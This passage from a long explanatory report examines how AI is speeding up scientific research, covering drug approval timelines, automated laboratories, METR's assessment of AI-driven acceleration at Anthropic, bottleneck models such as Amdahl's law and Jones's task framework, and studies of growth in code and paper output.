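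AI might also make the ideas more alike. About half of the scientists in the Google survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also said it made research in their field more ambitious. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant quoted by 许, worries that scientists who ask AI for ideas will crowd into the same popular topics. If thousands of laboratories ask the same model what to study next, they will tend to make the same errors, as agents in a swarm do.

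### When could a drug that AI helps to find today reach patients?

A new drug typically takes about eight years to get through clinical trials and approval. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that any drug approved by 2030 was probably already in the pipeline, and that AI was unlikely to contribute to approved products by then under the existing rules. At the typical pace, a drug that entered its first trial in December 2026 would reach the market around the end of 2034. To be approved by the end of 2030, it would have to finish in half the usual time. A molecule that a model generates today would have even less time, because someone has to make it and test it in animals before the first trial.

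Most of those years go into finding patients, treating them and waiting to see what happens. If doctors need to know whether a drug still works after two years, the trial has to last at least two years, however quickly an agent can analyse the results.

Some drugs that computers helped to find may well come out before 2030. Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, writes that a new generation of drugs that began with brute-force analysis of huge datasets is about to reach the market. But researchers must have discovered those drugs years ago, with older methods, so their approval would not show that today's models had sped anything up. Epoch AI similarly says that AI-enabled drugs arguably exist already, if "AI" includes methods that predate language models.

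Some drugs and vaccines can reach patients faster. During the pandemic, regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines for emergency use within a year of the virus's genome becoming public, because governments paid for companies to overlap steps they usually do one after another, and because so many people were catching the disease that trials gave results quickly. Manufacturers can also update some mRNA vaccines every year without repeating the whole approval process. And if AI finds a new use for an old drug, doctors already know a lot about its safety. A typical new cancer or Alzheimer's drug has none of these advantages.

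AI could help patients a great deal without shortening a single trial, if it picked better candidates. Epoch AI cites a failure rate of about 50% in each of three trial phases, so the share of drugs that succeed is

$$0.5^3 = 12.5\%.$$

If better design raised the success rate of each phase to 70%, the share would be

$$0.7^3 \approx 34\%.$$

The same number of first-phase trials would then produce 2.7 times as many approved drugs. Nobody could confirm such a large gain until many of these drugs had finished their trials in the 2030s.

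AI could save more time in the years before clinical trials. According to one estimate cited by Epoch AI, the median time from the start of research on a new biological target to the first clinical trial is 28 years. Trials and approval take another eight, for a total of 36. If AI halved the 28 years, the total would fall to 22, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. But much of the 28 years probably isn't continuous work on the drug. Researchers may have spent years waiting for someone to invent a better instrument or for a funder to take an interest.

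### Can AI run the laboratory as well?

Albergotti expects experiments to be automated too, with dexterous robots handling mice and slicing tissue in laboratories that run around the clock. A scientist would plan a study with a chatbot, then press a button to have a remote "cloud lab" carry it out. On this view, biology is too complicated for people to understand fully, but industrial-scale trial and error will find treatments anyway.

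A robot running around the clock works about four times as many hours a week as a person, but this speeds up only the steps that were limited by human labor. Cells in an incubator, for example, already grow overnight. Larger gains have to come from running many small experiments in parallel or from choosing the next ones better. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that Amodei's prediction for biology would require much faster experiments and better data.

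The clearest measured result of 2026 comes from OpenAI, which connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and asked it to make protein more cheaply. The laboratory used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein in a test tube with the molecular machinery of cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, which would take a person testing 100 a day more than 360 working days. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the cost of the protein fell by 40%, so the same budget now buys about 1.7 times as much. People still had to look after the reagents and improve the protocols.

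This is good evidence for a limited version of the frozen-model claim, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and is far behind current models. But the task suited automation almost as well as proofs suit Lean, because each test was small and quick, all of them used the same equipment, and the result was a number that a machine could read. The experiment also didn't compare GPT-5 with an older optimisation program given the same robots and the same 36,000 tests, so we don't know how much of the saving came from GPT-5 rather than the robots.

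Eve, a robot scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, does more of the research process. Its builders designed it for drug discovery and have since added language models and automated reasoning. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes how Eve reviewed what scientists know about baker's yeast, identified open questions, recommended experiments and evaluated the results before starting again. Choosing a question is harder than adjusting a recipe, so Eve is better evidence that AI can handle a whole cycle of research. But yeast is unusually convenient to study, because it divides every couple of hours, biologists have studied it for more than a century, and experiments on it don't need an ethics committee's approval.

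Blekhman reports that Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, has announced it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours, including tests in mice. Only one of the platform's six modules designs drugs. The company also built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance, and kept veterinarians and researchers on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory. That seems right, but AI may be why the reorganisation was worthwhile, since a company that needs a month to design its next molecule gains little from keeping staff on standby to test it.

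People remain involved in most of these laboratories, though their work is changing. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes automated laboratories working on subjects from batteries to cancer therapies, where students repair the runs remotely. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) reports that Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty was amazed when she first read a laboratory notebook entry that the model had written.

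Automated laboratories would remove the bottleneck only if they could do many more kinds of experiment, cost less, and work reliably without supervision. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that today's automated laboratories can do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. He also said the cost can be prohibitive. Reliability matters because a robot with a badly calibrated pipette can spoil a thousand experiments before anyone checks, many more than a student who mislabels one sample.

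They would also need a lot of capacity to keep up with the agents. The ten thousand agents described earlier could compare every pair of papers in a field within three and a half days and pick out 5,000 experiments. At the prices estimated for the Navier–Stokes run, that search would cost between $1 million and $10 million. If each experiment cost $10,000, running them all would cost $50 million. If each also occupied a robotic workstation for a week, the list would keep almost 100 workstations busy for a year, and the agents could have a second list ready before the first week of experiments was over.

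## Is AI speeding up AI research itself?

AI researchers do almost all of their work on computers. They write code, launch training runs and compare scores, so an agent can take part in every step without a laboratory. They also work for the companies that own the best models and many of the chips. This is probably the easiest experimental field for AI to speed up. But a large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so AI researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish, as biologists do.

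### How much do OpenAI's researchers use agents?

OpenAI has published two accounts of its own research. One, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), describes researchers who use coding agents all day, often several at once, and who write code faster and run more experiments than before. It reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure counts running time in units of eight hours. A researcher who leaves three agents running from nine to five adds three agent-workdays, even if the agents spend the day on an unimportant bug.

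OpenAI similarly warned that it expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to scale up.

The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

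When the success rate doubles, the benefit can grow much more than twofold. Suppose that a task takes a person three hours, that explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour, and that a failed attempt is worthless. In March, handing over such a task saved on average

$$0.23 \times 3 - 0.5 = 0.19 \text{ hours},$$

or 11 minutes. In October it saved 53 minutes, almost five times as much.

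The two success rates may cover different mixes of tasks, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The rates understate the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder tasks in October than in March, and overstate it if researchers had learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail.

Few other research groups could afford to use AI this heavily. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some used up to $23,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 for the median researcher and $5.75 million for the heaviest users. OpenAI pays only for the computing, but a university would pay the list price, and a year of AI use at the median researcher's rate would cost it eight times a $75,000 salary.

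### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR, an outside group, examine its records. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

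METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The twofold estimate is METR's overall judgement, whereas the estimate of 1.9 comes only from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain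 about how to combine it. The unredacted version might therefore not settle the matter either.

METR is partly independent of Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety.

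It is unclear which result would have suited Anthropic. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But its chief executive had called on the industry to slow down, and its safety policy sets a threshold at "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

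In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

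### Is the doubling real?

The estimate of 1.9 comes from comparing the slopes of two lines, and it changes with the choice of models and dates. Across the alternatives METR tried, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower because it reflects only chance, not other ways of setting up the comparison.

The most important alternative includes models from all developers, which lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, making the recent pace look faster by comparison, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, and 1.9 may still describe Anthropic fairly.

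A single jump can also be mistaken for a faster pace. Suppose a company's score rises 15 points a year for two years, then 25 points in the third year because one unusually large model adds 10 to the usual 15. That is 1.7 times the earlier rate, but the next year's gain will be only 15 again. Anthropic's Mythos, a larger model than the ones before it, might have been such a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this explanation could fit the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out because they continue the steeper trend.

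dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a mixture of the two, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data quite well. Some of the unreleased models also seem to be early versions of public ones, so the graph may contain fewer independent points than it appears to. Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, but an increase of about 50% is as defensible as a doubling.

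The index also covers a narrow kind of ability. Its tasks have answers a computer can check, and Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks. METR is uncertain how performance on such tasks relates to less well-defined work. Kinniment and colleagues found rapid gains in public models' time horizons, but they also measured those gains mostly on software tasks with checkable answers.

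### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the earlier rate, or to about 1.3 times if the total increase was only 1.4-fold.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress. It thinks other factors helped in late 2025, when progress first sped up. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". So any speed-up from AI so far has come from people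 working with it.

An economic argument suggests that AI's share is smaller. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from the fact that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI let Anthropic's staff produce more ideas, the company would have had a strong reason to buy more computing for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If labour and experiment compute both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of

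$$2^{0.55} \approx 1.46,$$

so AI labour alone would supply less than half of the increase. Tadepalli reaches the same conclusion about Anthropic, with a share below 50%.

This doesn't contradict METR's finding on training compute, because a company can give more chips to small experiments without making its largest training runs grow faster. But extra compute can explain faster progress only if it exceeds the usual growth. Kwa puts that growth at a tripling every year, which the old pace of progress already reflected. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders can't tell without the company's records whether it bought that much more.

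### How can a doubling imply that researchers work ten times as fast?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) uses a three-step calculation to infer the labour uplift behind the doubling. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

**Software is only part of progress.** A model improves when its developer trains it with more compute, or when researchers find methods that get more out of the same compute. Let *c* be the yearly progress that came from more training compute before the acceleration, and *s* the progress that came from better methods. The old pace was *c* + *s*. If that pace doubles while *c* stays the same, better methods have to supply the whole increase. They must therefore arrive faster by a factor of

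$$\frac{2(c+s)-c}{s} = 2+\frac{c}{s}.$$

This factor is 3 if compute and methods used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if methods contributed twice as much. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

**Software research needs compute for experiments as well as labour.** Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If experiment compute grows only at its usual rate, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

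**Ideas get harder to find.** Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep the new pace. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 for this reason.

An example shows how the last step could add that much. Suppose that methods improve 2.5 times as fast as before, which takes a labour uplift of 6.25 at the start. After six months, researchers have made 15 months of progress at the old pace, which is nine months more than the usual growth in staff and chips could make up for. If each year's worth of progress makes the next year's worth take 40% more effort (an invented figure), those nine months raise the effort needed by a factor of 1.29. Only labour can supply the difference, so it has to rise by the square of that, or 1.66:

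$$6.25 \times 1.66 \approx 10.$$

Cotra compares a labour uplift of 10 to living in a bubble in which ten days pass for every day outside, so that a person thinks, reads and types ten times faster. This is better than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because teammates get in each other's way and have to explain things to each other. An uplift of 10 would be extraordinary, since a company may not be able to get the same gain by hiring any number of people.

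The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table below starts from the case where the pace doubled and compute and methods previously contributed equally. It leaves out the adjustment for harder ideas. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| The overall pace rose 1.4-fold instead of twofold | 3.2 |
| AI caused only 80% of the increase | 6.8 |
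| Better methods supplied two thirds of earlier progress | 6.3 |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Labour has an exponent of one third | 27 |
| Experiment compute is also twice what its old trend would have given | 4.5 |

The calculation squares the measured acceleration, which magnifies any error in it. The choice between METR's two main estimates changes the result almost threefold. Cotra says that substantially more or less than 10 is plausible, so the figure is a rough estimate.

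### Does the growth in code point to the same answer?

Kwa works in the other direction, using Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to infer how much faster researchers must be working. The analysis doesn't use benchmark scores, so it can serve as a check on Cotra's result. Its simplest version gives a labour uplift of 2.8 from coding help.

That figure barely depends on whether extra code can replace other work, such as thinking and meetings, because researchers change how they spend their time. If code is little use without more thinking, they will spend less time coding and more time thinking, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more than eight times as productive. If extra code can replace other work, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller gain per hour is enough to produce eight times as much code. The two effects nearly cancel out. Kwa gets 2.75 in a case of the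 first kind and 3.07 in a case of the second.

The kind of code matters more, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than code on which an expensive experiment depends. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. People also ask AI for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have had it build a tool that draws the dependencies between tasks in a project, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. After such corrections, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

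That is a quarter of Cotra's figure, but the two refer to different times. Kwa used data from the second quarter of 2026, while Cotra estimates the uplift after several more months of faster progress. METR's 1.9 is an average over the year to October, so a figure from the spring is a reasonable match for it. With Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up the search for better methods about 1.8-fold. If those methods contribute half of all progress and training compute contributes the rest at its old pace, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

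$$\frac{1 + 1.8}{2} = 1.4.$$

This happens to equal METR's estimate for all developers and is well below 1.9. Coding help alone therefore accounts for roughly half of the acceleration measured on Anthropic's own models. The rest could come from AI's help with work other than coding, which Kwa deliberately left out. It could also come from extra compute for experiments, or from an earlier baseline that was too low.

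Kwa also assumes that researchers spend their time where it brings the most progress. A commenter on Kwa's note described a different experience in product development, where people could test more ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before. If the same is true of AI research, some of the extra experiments add very little progress.

### Can the staff tell how much faster they are?

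Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal polls on the company's Slack, estimates reached 12 in October. METR gave these polls little weight because people had answered them without much thought.

Productivity uplift is hard to estimate. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt points out that a fourfold uplift would have to cover everything the technical staff do, including meetings. An employee who has just finished a day's coding in an hour probably doesn't take meetings into account when estimating uplift. Greenblatt considered a true fourfold uplift very unlikely at the time.

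People report smaller gains from AI when asked about value rather than speed. METR (2026) surveyed engineers and researchers, who said AI let them work three times as fast at the median but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that the value multiplier was 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and predicted it would be 2.5 in March 2027. METR doubted the size of even these figures.

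Surveys can mislead in either direction. In early 2026, Anthropic used one to support the claim that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and objected that the survey was too small, that its framing and coarse answer options made the results hard to interpret, and that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it, which METR thinks happened later that year.

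### Will the speed-up feed on itself?

A better model can help build the next one, which can then help even more. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research. He thinks it is only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until AI is far beyond human abilities, even if nobody adds more chips, because that acceleration requires all three stages of a loop to be strong enough.

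In the first stage, a more capable model supplies more research labour. Davidson finds this link much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in the capabilities index seems to have caused a large rise in labour.

In the second stage, more labour adds to the total research effort, which also depends on compute. Some economists think a shortage of one input can cancel nearly all the benefit of the other. Davidson argues that the doubling rules out strong versions of this view, because labour grew faster while compute did not. Tadepalli would dispute the premise. Even if Davidson is right, compute could become the bottleneck later, when there are many more ideas to test. Some methods may also work only in very large training runs, so researchers could not discover them without more chips. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration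 over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

In the third stage, more effort produces a better model. Davidson thinks this link is a little stronger than he had believed, because some of the recent progress was unusually easy to make. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, gave developers large gains for relatively little effort. Any part of the speed-up that came from these easy gains can't be attributed to AI labour.

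Whether the loop accelerates depends on how the three stages combine. Suppose that every ten points on the index double the supply of research labour. If compute stays fixed and the two inputs matter equally, total effort rises by a factor of √2, or 1.41. If the next ten points take 1.3 times as much effort as the last ten, they will take

$$\frac{1.3}{1.41} \approx 0.92$$

times as long. Each step is then 8% shorter than the one before, and after ten steps progress is more than twice as fast. But if each step takes 1.5 times as much effort as the last, it also takes 6% longer, and progress slows down even though the models keep getting better at research. A small difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find decides between the two outcomes, and a single year of data from one company can't pin it down.

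Davidson concludes that whether AI progress would keep accelerating through a feedback loop "could go either way". Even without such a loop, he expects progress to become two to three times faster if AI takes over all AI research. All of this concerns the developers' own work, but money and data from customers could also strengthen the loop.

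## Why can research output grow faster than research progress?

When AI speeds up one step of research, people can produce far more at that step, but the other steps take as long as before. According to Amdahl's law in computer science, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). The sceptics' limit of two comes from this formula.

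| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 1,000 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |

If AI speeds up half of the work tenfold, making the AI a hundred times faster increases the overall speed by only about 10%. Using the original AI for 90% of the work would nearly triple the overall speed.

The formula assumes that people put the time they save into the steps that are still slow, which they may not do. Suppose a researcher spends half of each week drafting papers and half checking results, and AI makes drafting ten times as fast. By shifting time from drafting to checking, the researcher can draft and check 1.8 times as many papers. But a researcher who still spends half the week drafting will write ten times as many drafts and check no more of them than before. Output, counted in drafts, then rises tenfold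 without any extra progress.

### What if the budget moves to the slow steps?

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats a field as a collection of tasks that people or machines can do. The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strictly the remaining tasks limit the total. If *r*(*j*) is the amount of task *j* that gets done, the rate of progress is proportional to

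$$\left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\,dj\right]^{1/\theta}.$$

The number θ (theta) sets how much a shortage of one task limits overall output. If θ were 1, the formula would be an ordinary average, and plenty of one task could make up for a lack of another. When θ is negative, the scarcest tasks count most. At θ = −1 the tasks combine as they do in Amdahl's law, and as θ falls towards minus infinity, output comes to depend only on the scarcest task.

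Unlike the simple formula, Jones's model assumes that a laboratory can move money between steps. Suppose a project has two steps that each take a month and half the budget, and AI makes the first step instant and free. Under the simple formula, the project now takes one month instead of two. In Jones's model, the laboratory also spends the first step's budget on the second step, which then takes only half a month, so the project goes four times as fast.

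For θ = −1, the limit on the speed-up has a simple form. If *R* is the share of the original budget that went to tasks AI can't do, then even infinitely productive AI speeds up the field by no more than

$$\frac{1}{R^2}.$$

Jones takes a typical field to spend two thirds of its budget on people and one third on everything else, such as equipment. His main examples then look like this:

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | *R* | Largest possible speed-up |
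|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| Everything machines do now | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| Everything machines do now and a quarter of what people do | 1/2 | 4 |
| Everything machines do now and 90% of what people do | 1/15 | 225 |

A tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI can take over about half of the human tasks. Once it can take over 80% of them, that speed-up requires machines to be only about ten times as productive as they are now. Jones therefore expects the range of tasks AI can do to matter more than how well it does a few of them. Large gains are plausible in pure mathematics and software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, but much less plausible in drug development and particle physics.

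The limits depend heavily on θ. With *R* at one half, the limit is 8 if θ is −0.5, but only 2 if output depends entirely on the scarcest task. In 2019, Jones and a colleague estimated θ for hundreds of fields and got about −1 for the median field, but they compared teams made up of different people, and machines might combine with people differently. Jones also points out that computers can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, and that economics has sped up far less than that.

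Moving money to a slow step doesn't always speed it up, either. A laboratory that doubles its spending on old mice can study twice as many, but the mice won't age any faster. For steps like this, the simple formula is the better guide to how long a project takes.

Similar limits can apply between fields. A patient saved by a new cancer drug may still die of heart disease, so very fast progress in one field adds less to human lifespans than one might expect from its pace. And if each discovery makes the next one harder, the speed-up will be largest at the start.

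### Twice as many code changes at one company

Software is a good place to test these ideas because researchers can count both what programmers write and what people use. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by the number of pull requests (sets of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review).

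*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It took ten months to reach the target. By then the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

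It is less clear how much of this came from AI. Developers who started using AI gained about 1.5-fold compared with colleagues in the same months. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, and the data can't be used to tell whether better AI tools caused it. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. In code that dated from before 2022, the gain was about 12% and could have been due to chance.

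The company's pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only 50%, so there were twice as many per reviewer. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%.

Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and He and colleagues found no rise in bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. But these short-term signs could miss code that will be hard to maintain in two years. The study also didn't measure what the extra code did for the company's customers.

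### From lines of code to software that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the gains at stages closer to the user. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the increase about half a year after adoption for autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, and for agents that write code under the programmer's supervision.

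| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases of finished software | 10% | 20% |

Developers using supervised agents changed more than eight times as many lines of code but released only 1.2 times as many finished versions. Some of the difference arises because AI tends to write verbose code, but that can't explain why pull requests rose three times as much as releases.

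Demirer and colleagues fitted a model to the autocomplete figures in which each step combines the previous step's output with human effort. The best fit implies that the two are poor substitutes. On Jones's scale it corresponds to a θ of −3, which is stricter than his median of −1. With these values, an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next step by only

$$0.25^{-1/3} - 1 \approx 59\%$$

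if people there put in no more effort than before. The model is very simplified, since it assumes that every step works the same way, so this number is only a rough guide.

Their data on app stores suggest that another bottleneck comes after release. Developers added 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month to Apple's store before agents became common, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on Apple's store, on Google's store or among Chrome extensions. On Apple's store, the share of new apps that got fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

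The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for new apps than before. Some of the extra apps may still have found users. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with that many ratings would rise by a third. Software that companies write for their own use doesn't appear in these stores.

The two studies give conflicting evidence on whether gains would continue if models stopped improving. He et al. found that developers gained more the more they had used AI, and detected no additional benefit for AI users after three new models came out. By then, few developers were still working without AI, so the comparison was imprecise. Demirer et al. studied people who adopted Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as soon as it came out. Their gains levelled off under two versions of the underlying model and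 rose sharply with the third, Claude Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same for months, showed no such rise. This is fairly strong evidence that better models contributed to the gains, and that source of growth would disappear if models stopped improving.

### More papers, and fewer clues to their quality

Scientific papers are harder to evaluate than apps because no measure like downloads shows their value within three months. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched for statistical traces of AI writing in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. After their first abstract with such traces, authors posted more papers than similar authors who had not used AI. The increase was 36% in a repository that covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer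 science, 53% in biology and 60% in the social sciences and law.

The largest gains, up to 89%, went to authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. AI probably saved them time writing in English, and some of their extra papers may report good work that would otherwise have appeared later. But the figures may overstate the effect of AI, because an author in a busy period writes more abstracts that the detector could flag. The data also end in June 2024, before reasoning models, so they are better evidence of the pattern than of its current size.

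To study quality, Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether papers with more complex language in their abstracts were more likely to have been published by a peer-reviewed journal or conference. They were more likely if the paper had no traces of AI, but less likely if it did. Referees' scores at a large machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. Polished, complex prose used to be a weak sign of competence, and reviewers can no longer rely on it. An editor with more papers to sort and fewer clues may fall back on authors' reputations, which would hurt newcomers whom AI has helped to publish.

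### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

More papers would bring less progress if they all covered the same topics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But papers that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower than the same number of other papers, and the scientists who followed up on them engaged less with one another.

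Most of these papers used older methods, such as neural networks that classify images, and they clustered in areas with plentiful data. An agent that reads the literature and proves theorems depends less on large datasets. Papers that share a method also tend to resemble each other, so the result doesn't show that a whole field narrows when some of its researchers adopt AI.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares whole fields before and after 2022, when language models came into wide use. The variety of topics stayed about the same in physics and mathematics. In computer science, it had been shrinking for years, and the decline may have slowed slightly. The health and life sciences were the only fields where an existing decline became much steeper after 2022, and the timing alone isn't enough to establish that AI was responsible.

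Agents may narrow research more than scientists who use AI as an assistant do. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five agent systems and five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas. The ideas were more alike than human papers in the same area and stayed much closer to the papers the agents started from than later human work did. Duplicated effort could therefore be a problem even for swarms that mix models from several developers. However, a small step from a known result can still be worth taking, and people who run agents can instruct them to explore further from their starting papers.

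Some evidence also suggests that AI broadens what scientists read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that when Microsoft added an AI chat to Bing in 2023, people who came to a preprint repository from Bing began to open books, newer papers and less-cited papers more often, compared with people who came from Google. Authors who adopted AI also cited slightly newer work. But scientists could well read more widely and still choose the same few popular topics.

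### Twice as many submissions to STOC

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. It lists 1,665 for 2027, even though no author could appear on more than five. Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and tripled from 20,000 to 60,000 at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

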